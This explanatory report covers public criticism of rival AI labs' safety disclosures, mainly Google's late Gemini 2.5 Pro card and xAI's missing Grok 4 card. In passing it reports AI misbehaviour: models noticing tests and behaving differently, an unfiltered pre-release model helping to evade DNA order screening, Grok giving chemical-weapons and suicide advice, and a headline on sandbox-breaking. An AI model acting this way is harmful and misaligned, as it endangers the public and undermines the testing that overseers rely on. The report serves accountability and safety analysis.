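# Public criticism by AI lab researchers of rival labs' safety disclosures

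## What is a system card, and which AI companies had promised to publish one?

Frontier labs, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable, usually publish a safety report with each major model. These labs include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, which has operated as SpaceXAI since it became part of SpaceX in 2026. Since 2025, researchers at some of these companies have publicly criticised rivals for releasing a model with no safety report, or with one that was late or lacked detail. In the best-known case, OpenAI and Anthropic staff criticised xAI over its Grok 4 model in July 2025.

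A system card is a report in which an AI developer describes what a model can do, what risks it carries and how the developer tested it for safety. Most companies use that name, and some call it a model card.

### What a card contains

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is a typical recent example. OpenAI published it on 17 November 2026, the day it released its flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra. The card also covers a second model, GPT-6.2 Sol. It opens with a summary and a description of the training data, then describes how OpenAI uses the models inside the company. The main part is an assessment under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's standing safety policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model shows them.

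OpenAI tracks three such capabilities: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and "AI self-improvement", roughly the ability to do the work of AI research. It tests for them with dangerous capability evaluations, which check whether a model could help cause severe harm, and sorts the results into levels, of which High and Critical matter most. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes the results for those two models. OpenAI judged both Critical for cyber and High for biology and chemistry, and judged Astra, but not Sol, High for self-improvement.

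*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes some of the biology tests behind these judgments. For one, Bio-Probe, OpenAI collected 21 experimental results that seven academics had obtained in 2025 or 2026 and had not yet made public. The model reads the background and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. In another test, Sequitur Research, an outside tester, measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow Astra could carry out alone, using three harmless organisms in place of dangerous ones.

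A card also covers ordinary capabilities and everyday safety. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for its previous flagship, includes results on medical questions, conversations about self-harm, protections for users under 18, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse. OpenAI tested safeguards separately and reports that the model's resistance to malicious instructions hidden in outside material rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The company Gray Swan ran further tests of this kind. OpenAI also lists evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Apollo Research, both on whether the model behaves as its developer intends.

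### What a reader can check, and what needs trust

Anyone can check whether a system card exists, when it was published, which kinds of test it includes, which outside testers it names, and whether the developer has changed it since. The reporting lag is the number of days between a model's first public availability and the publication of its first card. It was zero for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI keeps a change log, and the one for GPT-6 Astra has several entries from the first month. On 22 September 2026, for example, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the earlier runs.

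Safety testing by people outside the developer allows a stronger check when the testers publish their own account. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, did so in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio got access to the model on 26 October, sent OpenAI its first findings on 30 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release.

In one test, SecureBio asked the model for help evading the screening of DNA orders, which exists to stop people from buying dangerous sequences. It used an early version with OpenAI's biological filters switched off, to see how the model itself would respond. The model refused only 2.1% of the requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them under the same condition. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied an updated version that refused every request. Versions with full production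 safeguards had refused throughout, so ordinary users would not have received this help. The low refusal rate still mattered because people can sometimes get around filters, and a developer can switch them off for trusted customers.

This is good evidence that outside testing can change a model before release. SecureBio kept control of its own methods, but OpenAI chose which versions SecureBio could test and when. SecureBio posted the account on 2 December, fifteen days after the release.

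Readers have to take other parts of a card on trust. Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun Bio-Probe without the unpublished data. OpenAI also reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, but readers can't inspect the tasks or the flags.

Whether a model crosses a danger threshold is even harder to check. Reviewing the card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agreed with Anthropic that the model had not reached the company's next biological threshold, but complained that Anthropic gave no clear idea of what score would have reached it. Without that, outsiders can't tell how the scores led to the decision. The review also points out that METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, had tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than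 the one Anthropic released.

Even an honest and complete system card can mislead, because models increasingly suspect when they are being tested. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted twin, Fable 5.2, voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic concedes that this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. OpenAI reports a similar increase for GPT-6.2 Astra.

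Comparing cards from two companies is difficult. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) note in *Model cards...collect 'em all?* that labs often test different things, and that even on the same benchmark they may use different versions, tools or settings. Labs also define danger levels differently. OpenAI uses High and Critical, while Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 separates CB-1, help with making known chemical or biological weapons, from CB-2, help with making novel ones. So a researcher who calls a rival's card thin can rarely prove it by comparing scores. The best-supported complaints are simpler, such as that a lab published no card, published it weeks late, or left out a whole category of test.

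### The White House commitments, July 2023

Laws in some places now require safety reports from frontier developers. In early 2025 the main yardstick was a pair of voluntary promises.

The Biden administration announced the earlier commitment on 21 July 2023. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists the seven companies that made it: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI was not among them.

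The text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In its sixth point the companies commit to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports should include:

- the safety evaluations the company ran, including those for dangerous capabilities so far as it can responsibly disclose them
- significant limitations in performance that bear on where people should use the model
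- the model's effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias
- the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave

This is close to a description of a modern system card. The argument is over which models need one and by when.

The scope clause limits the promise to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", such as models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any others then available. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, found the explicit focus on frontier models notable. But "current" has two possible meanings. If it means July 2023, the threshold stays at GPT-4's level, and almost every flagship model since then needs a report. If it means the date of each release, the threshold rises with every advance, and a company does not have to publish a report for a new model that only equals the best rival.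 The named models fit the fixed threshold somewhat better, since there would be little reason to list them if they would be outdated within months. But the text is ambiguous, and it does not specify who decides whether one model is "overall more powerful" than another.

"Significant" has no definition either. A company could argue that a minor upgrade, or a smaller and cheaper version of an existing model, does not count. Companies could also dispute whether a model has had a "public release" when it is first offered as a preview or only to paying customers.

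The promise has no deadline, so a company that publishes a card a month after release can say it has kept its word. But the stated purpose of the reports is to help users understand the known capabilities and limitations of the systems they use, and users can't do that when a model has no card. I think the companies have the stronger case on the promise's wording and the critics on its purpose.

The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. Until then, nobody was responsible for enforcing the commitments. When they came out, PBS reported that they did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

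### The Seoul commitments, May 2024

The second promise, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, came out of an international summit in Seoul, and the UK government announced it on 21 May 2024. The sixteen original signatories were all seven of the White House companies, Cohere, G42, IBM, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai and xAI. The UK government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has an entry for 7 February 2025 adding further organisations.

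The firmest commitment here was to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The framework has to set out the thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable and what the company will do if a model reaches them. By March 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, most of the large signatories had published a framework, and xAI had published a draft. Mistral AI, Inflection AI, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute had published neither.

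A safety framework is a policy for all of a company's models, and a system card is a report on one of them. The Seoul text is weaker on reports. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, the companies affirm their commitment to "current best practices", including to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". That phrase comes almost word for word from the heading of the White House's sixth point, but the Seoul version leaves out the detail that followed it. It doesn't list what a report should contain or mention a report for each release, and it sets no date.

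xAI therefore signed up to the general phrase and never to the specific one. A defender of the company could say that it had promised no particular document. That defence is weaker than it first appears, because two numbered paragraphs of the Seoul text bear on the same question. In paragraph I the companies undertake to assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it. In paragraph VII they undertake to provide public transparency on how they carry out this and the other commitments. Taken together, these seem to me to require a company to tell the public something about the assessment of a newly released model, whether or not it calls the result a card.

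Paragraph VII has an exception that lets companies withhold information if publishing it "would increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information" to a degree disproportionate to the benefit for society. Each company makes that judgment for itself. Even then, it should share the details with "trusted actors", including its home government, as appropriate. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) starts from these clauses, which leave the question in its title open. The exception can justify omitting details of a test on pathogens, for example, but it is hard to see how it could justify publishing nothing at all.

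The Seoul text has the broader scope of the two. It defines frontier AI as models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones, so it includes a model that only equals the best rival.

Like the White House text, the Seoul text has no penalty for a company that breaks it, and there was already some reason to doubt that companies would keep such promises. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* noted that four developers had agreed at an earlier summit, at Bletchley in England, to open their systems to testing before release. Politico had reported in late April 2024 that three of them had not yet given the UK institute that access.

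### Three kinds of critic

This report covers peer criticism, meaning public criticism of one frontier lab's conduct by a current employee of another. It is easy to confuse with complaints from former employees and outsiders, partly because all three groups often make the same point in the same week.

Outsiders include campaigners, journalists and legislators. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, grades the companies on safety. In its December 2025 *AI Safety Index*, Anthropic got the best score in every domain, and xAI and Meta were among the companies well behind the top three. Outsiders like these have no product competing with the models they judge, but they mostly rely on what the companies choose to publish.

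Former employees may know things about their old company that it never published. They may also have a grievance, or obligations to the company that limit what they can say.

A current employee of a rival lab who has helped write a system card knows what the tests involve and roughly how long they take, so they are hard to mislead with excuses about time or difficulty. But they usually know no more about the other company's unpublished testing than a journalist does, and their employer may gain if customers lose confidence in a competitor. Anyone can check their claim that the other company published no card, but if they say it ran no tests, they are probably guessing unless the company has confirmed it.

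The difference also matters when judging why a company published a card. If the card came out a month after both a rival's researcher and a senator complained, the timing alone cannot show which complaint prompted it. Some critics also fit more than one description. A researcher who has left OpenAI for Anthropic and criticises OpenAI is both a former employee and a competitor's employee, and may have inside knowledge as well as a commercial interest. Such a case counts as peer criticism, with the earlier job noted.

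## Who faulted Google and OpenAI for late or missing reports in early 2025?

In early 2025, the people who publicly complained about missing safety reports were outsiders: journalists, think-tank policy experts, a campaign group and eventually a large group of British lawmakers. Most of their complaints were about Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released on 25 March 2025 without a system card.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro, March to June 2025

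Google first offered the model free to anyone as "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental" and claimed that it led common benchmarks by "meaningful margins". Within days Transformer, a weekly newsletter on AI, called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory and noted that Google's announcement did not contain the word "safety".

The newsletter Transformer complained that Google had broken its promise to the White House to publish reports on major models, and that without a report nobody outside the company could tell whether it had done any safety evaluations. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their own models were close to being able to help people build biological weapons, and Google was now offering a supposedly better model. Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, had not replied to Transformer's request for comment when the newsletter published.

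A Google spokesperson told Fortune on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that a safety report and model cards were "forthcoming". On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, gave TechCrunch a fuller explanation, which TIME later recounted. She said the model was an "experimental" release and that Google had already run its safety tests. She explained that Google releases such models in a limited way, collects feedback, improves them, and publishes a card when it launches the production version.

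In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, a Fortune article of 9 April, Nolan and Kahn (2025) pointed out that Google had still not published the card a week after the first statement. They quoted Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, who said the failures were especially disappointing because the companies had volunteered to write these reports. If they kept failing, he said, lawmakers would have to require the reports. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Fortune that nobody would bring a car or a plane to market quickly and look into its safety later. Fortune also asked Google whether it had given the model to the UK AI Security Institute or its American counterpart for testing. Google did not answer, although it had given the UK institute earlier Gemini models.

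Google published the card on 16 April, after a 22-day reporting lag, together with a "preview" version of the model. In *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, Kahn and Nolan (2025) report that a company spokesperson called any suggestion that Google had broken its commitments "inaccurate". Google said it would publish a more detailed technical report when the final version of the Gemini 2.5 family was fully available.

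Google published its first detailed results on dangerous capabilities on 28 April, 34 days after the release, in a 17-page update to the card. According to TIME, Google concluded that the model had made significant but not yet dangerous progress in areas including hacking. A longer report appeared in late June, about three months after the public first got the model, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025).

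### What the April card left out

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is about seven pages long, with a full page taken up by a table of benchmark scores against rival models. The numerical safety results fit in one short table of five automated tests. Google gave each score only as a change from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. For example, violations of its safety policies in text conversations fell by 3.6 percentage points, and the tone of the model's refusals improved by 5.7 points. Google did not give the starting figures, so readers can't tell how often either model broke the rules. Google described the main safety limitations as refusing harmless requests and sometimes sounding "preachy".

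Bankston called the card "meager". He objected in particular that it had no results from red-teaming, in which testers try to trick a model into dangerous output such as instructions for a biological weapon. He suggested two explanations. Google might not have finished its safety testing before the release, or even by mid-April. Or it might have finished and adopted a new policy of withholding results until every Google user had the model.

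Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, cites two more critics. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, said that such a sparse report, published weeks after launch, made it impossible to check whether Google was keeping its public safety commitments. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, said Google had last published results of dangerous capability tests ten months earlier, in June 2024, for a model it had announced that February. Google had also not published a report for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model it had announced the week before, though a spokesperson said one was "coming soon".

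Both men also complained that the card did not mention Google's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. The card dated 16 April does mention it. Google lists "Frontier Safety Framework evaluations" among the types of test it carried out and links to the framework, which Google DeepMind had last updated on 4 February 2025. But the card gives no results from those evaluations and no indication of whether the model came close to any of the framework's thresholds. Either the critics were wrong about the mention or Gülen paraphrased them loosely. Their underlying point still holds, because readers could not tell from the card how the model had done under Google's own policy.

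The card did not mention outside testing. Google described "assurance evaluations" by people outside the team that developed the model, but they seem to have been other Google staff. The 28 April update referred to "third-party external testers" without naming them.

Google also seems to have weakened a promise between versions of the card. On 16 April it wrote in the introduction that it would publish reports on dangerous capability evaluations "at regular cadences, including one coming soon". In the version of *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) updated on 9 May, Google replaced that sentence with a promise of one technical report per model family and said that it might update cards from time to time. By then it had published its 28 April results, presumably the ones "coming soon".

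Google was more cautious with its next step, an enhanced reasoning mode for Gemini 2.5 Pro called Deep Think. In *Gemini 2.5*, a blog post from its developer conference in May, the company said it was taking extra time to run more frontier safety evaluations and hear from safety experts because Deep Think was "defining the frontier". In March, Google had also described Gemini 2.5 Pro as ahead of its rivals.

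### The letter from UK lawmakers

PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to developing frontier AI, protested over Gemini 2.5 Pro outside Google DeepMind's London office on 30 June. In *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025), the group calls this its biggest protest yet. Its volunteers also emailed their MPs and asked them to sign an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

TIME reported on 29 August that 60 parliamentarians had signed the letter. PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures as well as MPs and peers at Westminster. The signatories include Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary; Baroness Kidron, a campaigner on digital rights; and Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that his group was also concerned about other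 companies and had picked Google because it was close by.

The signatories accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, and paragraph VIII in particular, in which companies promise to explain how outsiders take part in assessing their models. They made three demands:

- Google should treat any model that the public can use as deployed
- it should publish a timeline for the safety reports on all its future models
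- it should say, for each release, which government agencies and other outsiders tested the model, and when

They wrote that a minimal card appeared "a month later", though it took 22 days, and they did not mention the longer June report. Neither the error nor the omission affects the complaint about outside testing, since Google had still not named any testers.

A Google spokesperson told TIME that the company had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the UK AI Security Institute and with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Google said the institute received the model only after its release on 25 March. TIME did not report when the other three received it.

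That admission changes how one reads Google's official statement. The spokesperson said that "as part of our development process" the company's models undergo checks by the UK institute and others, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Most people would take this to mean that the institute had tested the model before its public release. Nolan, who quoted the statement in Fortune the same day, did not report when the institute got access.

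### Did Google break its promises?

Google's "experimental" defence fails on the facts. Doshi described a limited rollout, but days earlier Google had given the model to all of its free users, hundreds of millions of people, and had written on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap". The White House promise applies to significant "public releases" and has no exception for experimental ones. Google had also said that the model beat its rivals, so it was powerful enough to be covered even on the narrower reading of the scope clause.

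The card is further evidence against the defence. Google published it for the "preview" version, but ran its benchmarks on a model whose identifier ends in "exp-03-25", the experimental release of 25 March. PauseAI calls the two essentially the same model. If the model was ready for a card in April, it's hard to see why it wasn't in March.

Google has a better argument on timing, because neither the White House commitment on reports nor the Seoul text sets a deadline. However, the introduction to the White House document describes a duty to make sure that products are safe "before introducing them to the public", which it says means testing them and "making the results of those assessments public". If publishing the results is part of making a product safe to launch, a card that comes three weeks later is late. But this passage is a statement of principle, not one of the numbered commitments.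 Google had also signed a code of conduct that the G7 countries drew up in October 2023. Nolan and Kahn quote its promise to report publicly on the capabilities and limitations of advanced systems, but that passage sets no deadline either.

Requiring a report on the day of release could also lead a lab to rush its tests, or to move safety staff from more useful work to finishing a document. Publication within a month might be a reasonable compromise. Google's first model card would have met that deadline, but its dangerous capability results would not have. A company that wants such a rule can announce it before a launch, but Google announced none in March, and its statement of 2 April gave no date.

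Google's plan to publish a full report "once per model family" is harder to reconcile with the White House promise it signed. That promise covers each significant release, and one family can include several. Bankston worried that Google would stop publishing separate results for versions it adapts for uses such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the model they are based on.

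It is also unclear whether Google finished its tests in time. In paragraph I of the Seoul text, the companies undertake to assess a model's risks before deploying it. Google says it did, and wrote in the April card that it had carried out a range of evaluations "prior to release", but didn't say whether it meant the experimental release or the preview. If it had completed all the tests by 25 March, it could have published at least the main findings then. If it ran some of them during the following three weeks, the public had the model before Google knew the results. Nobody outside Google can settle this without the dates of the tests, and in their third demand the lawmakers asked for dates only from outside testers.

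Paragraph I also says that companies should consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". This wording is loose enough to allow the UK institute's late access. But late access defeats much of the purpose of outside testing, since the institute's findings could not affect the decision to release. SecureBio's findings on GPT-6.2 Astra, by contrast, reached OpenAI in time for a fix.

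Google's position is weakest on paragraph VIII. Under that paragraph, as worded in AGORA's copy of the text, companies will explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments are involved in assessing the risks of their models. It lacks paragraph VII's exception for sensitive commercial information. Because of the words "if at all", Google could have complied with one sentence stating that no government had tested the model before release. Instead, Google left Fortune's question unanswered in April and, according to PauseAI, did not state in its technical reports up to June whether governments had taken part.

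PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a background paper for the letter, argues that Google violated the "spirit" of paragraph I and "explicitly" violated paragraph VIII. The distinction is fair, though Google could reply that paragraph VIII asks for a general account of how a company uses outside testers, not a statement about each model. The wording allows this reading, but a general account would not have revealed whether a government had tested a model that Google claimed was the best in the world. Google gave a partial answer five months after the release, in an email to a magazine.

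### Deep research, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4

In February 2025, a few weeks before Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI also released its research tool, deep research, without a system card. OpenAI said it had done "rigorous safety testing" beforehand, and it published its report 22 days after the release by TIME's count, the same lag as for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Transformer noted that OpenAI, unlike Google, had told it something about the safety testing when asked. The lapse got much less attention than Google's, and Transformer, Fortune and TIME all mentioned it in passing in articles about Gemini.

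OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and said it would not publish a safety report for it. The company said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's own reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, beat it on many benchmarks. OpenAI did publish a report for those two models in the same week.

OpenAI's defence is better than Google's. According to OpenAI, GPT-4.1 fell outside the Seoul definition of frontier AI. The White House commitments set an ambiguous threshold, and they probably required a report on GPT-4.1 only if that threshold stayed at the level of GPT-4.

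The argument is weak because a model's rank does not determine how dangerous it is. OpenAI's safety evaluation of GPT-4o, an earlier model, had found some risks, though below the level at which it would have considered the model unsafe to release. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was more capable, and as Kahn and Nolan pointed out, nobody outside the company could tell whether it had passed that level. A short note with the results of the same tests would have answered the question, and would have taken little effort if OpenAI had already run them.

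The same week, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework. According to Kahn and Nolan, the company would now consider releasing a model that posed a "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one. Under a rule like that, the risks of rivals' models directly affect OpenAI's release decisions, and OpenAI can learn about those risks most easily from the rivals' system cards. So its researchers had a professional reason to want Google to publish, apart from any wish to embarrass a competitor.

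Meta did publish a card for Llama 4, released the same spring. Kahn and Nolan judged it similar in length and detail to the one Google had just published for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and wrote that AI safety experts had criticised it too. They did not name those experts or say what the experts thought was missing, so the criticism is hard to assess beyond the comparison with Google. Bankston called the general pattern of companies rushing models to market with thin documentation a "race to the bottom".

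### Where the rival labs' researchers were

Reporters at Fortune, TIME, Transformer and Dataconomy covered these releases and quoted think-tank experts, academics, campaigners, politicians and a bishop. They quoted no current employee of OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta criticising Google, and no current employee of any rival criticising OpenAI. Bankston's detailed thread on X criticising the April card became news because Fortune picked it up. Some researchers may have posted complaints on social media that reporters missed, but any such posts played no visible part in the public argument. There is therefore no good reason to credit peer criticism for Google's card of 16 April or the fuller results of 28 April, though it is at least plausible that press coverage prompted them.

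We can only guess why rivals kept quiet. An OpenAI researcher who criticised Google in April would have been asked about deep research or GPT-4.1, and someone at Meta would have had to defend the Llama 4 card. Anthropic's staff had less to be embarrassed about, since none of the four disputed releases was theirs. Samuel Marks of Anthropic did remark that Google and OpenAI had issues too, but that was in July, while he was criticising xAI.

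## What did OpenAI and Anthropic researchers say about Grok 4?

Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, criticized xAI on X on 13 July 2025, four days after it released Grok 4. On 15 July Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave to work on safety at OpenAI, posted a longer complaint. Both objected that xAI had published nothing about its safety testing, and both pointed to the model's troubling behavior. Reporters tended to merge these complaints, partly because Grok had been in the news the week before for praising Hitler.

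### 4 to 17 July 2025

Grok is both xAI's family of models and the chatbot built on them, which answers people on X, Musk's social network. Zvi Mowshowitz's *No, Grok, No* recounts that xAI upgraded the chatbot over the 4 July weekend and that Musk announced a significant improvement. On 8 July the chatbot made antisemitic posts, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". It was at least the third such embarrassment, after an episode over South Africa and an instruction not to criticise particular people.

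Musk presented Grok 4 the next evening, Wednesday 9 July, in an hour-long livestream, calling it the "smartest AI in the world". Futurism complained that he glossed over the week's posts. Simon Willison (2025), an independent developer who blogs about AI, wrote on 10 July that the model had become available the previous night to paying subscribers and developers.

Benchmark results gave the boast some support. Scientific American reported that Grok 4 ranked first overall on the benchmarking platform Artificial Analysis, narrowly ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro and a version of OpenAI's o4-mini. It was also the best publicly available model on both editions of ARC-AGI, puzzles meant to measure humanlike general intelligence. So Grok 4 clearly met the Seoul definition of frontier AI.

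Willison, who was outside the labs, made the first complaint about Grok 4's missing card on 10 July, three days before Marks did. On 12 July he linked to an Associated Press report that Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions.

Marks's post followed on 13 July, UTC. The date comes from the post's ID number, which X generates from the time of posting and which appears in the link in KnowTechie's *Top AI researchers warn against xAI's 'reckless' safety culture*. Barak posted his thread two days later. Maxwell Zeff of TechCrunch then wrote an article that Zvi's *AI #125* describes as being about how extraordinary it was that researchers at other labs were criticizing xAI. Futurism picked up the story from TechCrunch, and Fortune published its own article on 17 July.

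### Marks's argument

Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal*, and Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, quote the main parts of what Marks wrote. His argument runs like this:

1. Other major labs assess a model's safety before they release it and document what they find. Google and OpenAI "have issues", but they do at least this much.
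2. xAI launched Grok 4 without any documentation of its safety testing.
3. So xAI broke with the best practices of the industry, and its conduct was "reckless".

Nobody disputed that xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4. The claim about other labs is roughly true of their most powerful models, though the model cards Google and Meta published that spring had little detail.

Marks's claim that these labs assess safety "pre-deployment" had weaker support. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only public evidence that Google had finished its tests before the release was Google's own statement.

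The timing also makes the comparison less damning. Google had not published a model card four days after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro either, so it would have failed Marks's test in March.

Two facts support singling out xAI anyway. By the eighth day after launching its model, Google had told Fortune that a safety report was on its way. Fortune asked xAI whether a card for Grok 4 existed or would appear, and had received no answer when it published, also on the eighth day after launch. Google had also published such reports before, and xAI had not. AI Lab Watch, in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, describes the card that xAI published in August as the company's first. On 13 July there was little reason to think that a card was merely late.

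Marks overreached when he wrote that the other labs do "something, anything" to assess safety and document findings, then added, "xAI does not." Read literally, this means that xAI did no testing, which he had no way of knowing. In another post he wondered what evaluations xAI had run, whether it had done them properly and whether the results called for extra safeguards. That post makes the complaint better, because there he allows that xAI may have run tests and asks for the information that a card would contain.

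Calling a company "reckless" implies that it released a model without knowing what the model could do, or knew and released it without safeguards. A company that tests a model carefully but keeps the results to itself is secretive. A missing system card shows secrecy and gives some reason to suspect recklessness, because a company with reassuring results would usually want to publish them.

Marks based his criticism on what other companies do, and in the passages that reporters quoted he did not mention any promise xAI had made. He could have cited the Seoul commitments, which Nolan raised in Fortune. They refer to "current best practices" in public reporting, so what xAI had promised depends partly on what the rest of the industry does. If Marks was right about the industry, xAI had also broken its promise.

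### Barak's argument

Barak wrote that he had been reluctant to post because he works for a competitor, but that it was "not about competition". He said he appreciated xAI's scientists and engineers and called the company's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Zvi reproduces the thread, in which Barak calls MechaHitler "the smallest problem" and goes on to the larger ones:

- xAI had published no system card and no information about any safety or dangerous capability evaluations.
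- It was unclear whether xAI had done any safety training, meaning the stage in which a developer teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The model gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods.
- Grok's "companion mode" took the worst existing problems with emotional dependence on chatbots and tried to amplify them.

Barak then contrasted xAI with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which he wrote at the very least publish a model card with some evaluations. He set this bar deliberately low, since "some evaluations" covers even the single short table of safety scores in Google's April card. His own employer, OpenAI, had released GPT-4.1 without a report three months earlier, so the comparison holds for the companies' flagship models but not for some of their others.

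Al-Sibai mistakenly includes DeepSeek, a Chinese company, among the labs that Barak praised for publishing cards. Barak mentioned DeepSeek for a different comparison. He wrote that its R1 model is easy to jailbreak but at least sometimes needs a jailbreak, whereas Grok would apparently give harmful advice to anyone who asked. He added that DeepSeek had released its model openly and xAI had not. He didn't explain why this mattered, but presumably he meant that outsiders can download and study an open model themselves, which partly makes up for a missing report.

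Barak was more cautious than Marks, saying only that nobody could tell whether xAI had skipped safety training. Grok 4's harmful answers could mean that xAI did no such training, did it badly, or weakened its effect with later changes. Barak gave no test results in the thread, but an anonymous user of LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, tested Grok 4 and reported that it had "no meaningful safety guardrails".

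Barak's complaint about companions concerned a product that xAI had just added to Grok. Its best-known character, Ani, is an anime-style girlfriend. Barak offered no data on how the product affected users, and there was probably little or none so soon after the launch. But others drew the same conclusion from its design. Zvi, who had seen the instructions that xAI gave Ani, told his readers not to use it. Proton VPN, a privacy company, argued that xAI had tuned the character to trigger compulsive use and extract personal data. Barak's phrase "the worst issues we currently have" seems to refer to the AI industry in general, not only xAI.

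In the last part of the thread Barak explains why he thinks the small failures matter. People often separate "mundane safety", such as preventing hateful or harmful chat, from catastrophic risks such as AI-assisted weapons. Barak argued that both need the same habits:

- testing models for risks
- publishing the results
- researching ways to reduce the risks
- monitoring models after release

He wrote that if the industry does not practise these on today's problems, it will be badly prepared for bigger ones. Peter Wildeford, the think-tank researcher who had criticised Google's April card, raised a similar concern that week. He asked how a company that cannot stop its AI from calling itself MechaHitler, a fairly easy problem with low stakes, will handle far more capable systems whose failures are harder to notice.

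This argument depends on the link between the two kinds of failure. A company could be lax about offensive speech on purpose and still be strict about pathogens. Musk has marketed Grok as less politically correct than its rivals, so some of its behaviour reflects a choice. Barak's reasoning is stronger for advice on chemical weapons, because nobody at xAI can have wanted Grok to give it, and a company that has not stopped it has a gap in the process that guards against catastrophes.

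He did not want Grok to fail, and he closed by arguing against people who hope that a bad enough accident will force the industry to improve. Those who say that things must get worse before they get better, he wrote, usually only make things worse.

### Missing documents and bad behaviour

Anyone could confirm the complaint about documents by looking for a card on xAI's website and finding none, and xAI could answer it only by publishing one. The complaints about Grok 4's behaviour took some testing to confirm, and xAI could address them by changing the product without publishing any test results.

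The MechaHitler posts belong entirely to the complaint about behaviour because, as Nolan notes, they came from an earlier version of Grok, so even a thorough card for Grok 4 would not have covered them. Al-Sibai reported that Barak had called the MechaHitler scandal "completely irresponsible", but Barak used the phrase for xAI's handling of safety and ranked the scandal lowest on his list. A reader of the headline could easily think that OpenAI and Anthropic staff had mostly objected to racist posts, when their main objection was that xAI had kept its testing secret.

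The complaint about the companion Ani also has little to do with documents. Ani is a feature xAI built on top of its models, and a model card may well leave out such features.

xAI did respond on behaviour. On 12 July it published an explanation of the antisemitic posts through the Grok account on X, which Willison reproduces. According to xAI, its staff noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July and ran experiments, including some in which they removed parts of the chatbot's instructions, to find the cause. They blamed three passages:

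- one telling Grok to "tell it like it is" and not to fear offending people who are politically correct
- one telling it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering
- one telling it to reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging

xAI said the combined effect was that Grok set aside its core values to be engaging and echoed any hate speech already in the conversation. The company also apologised for "the horrific behavior many experienced".

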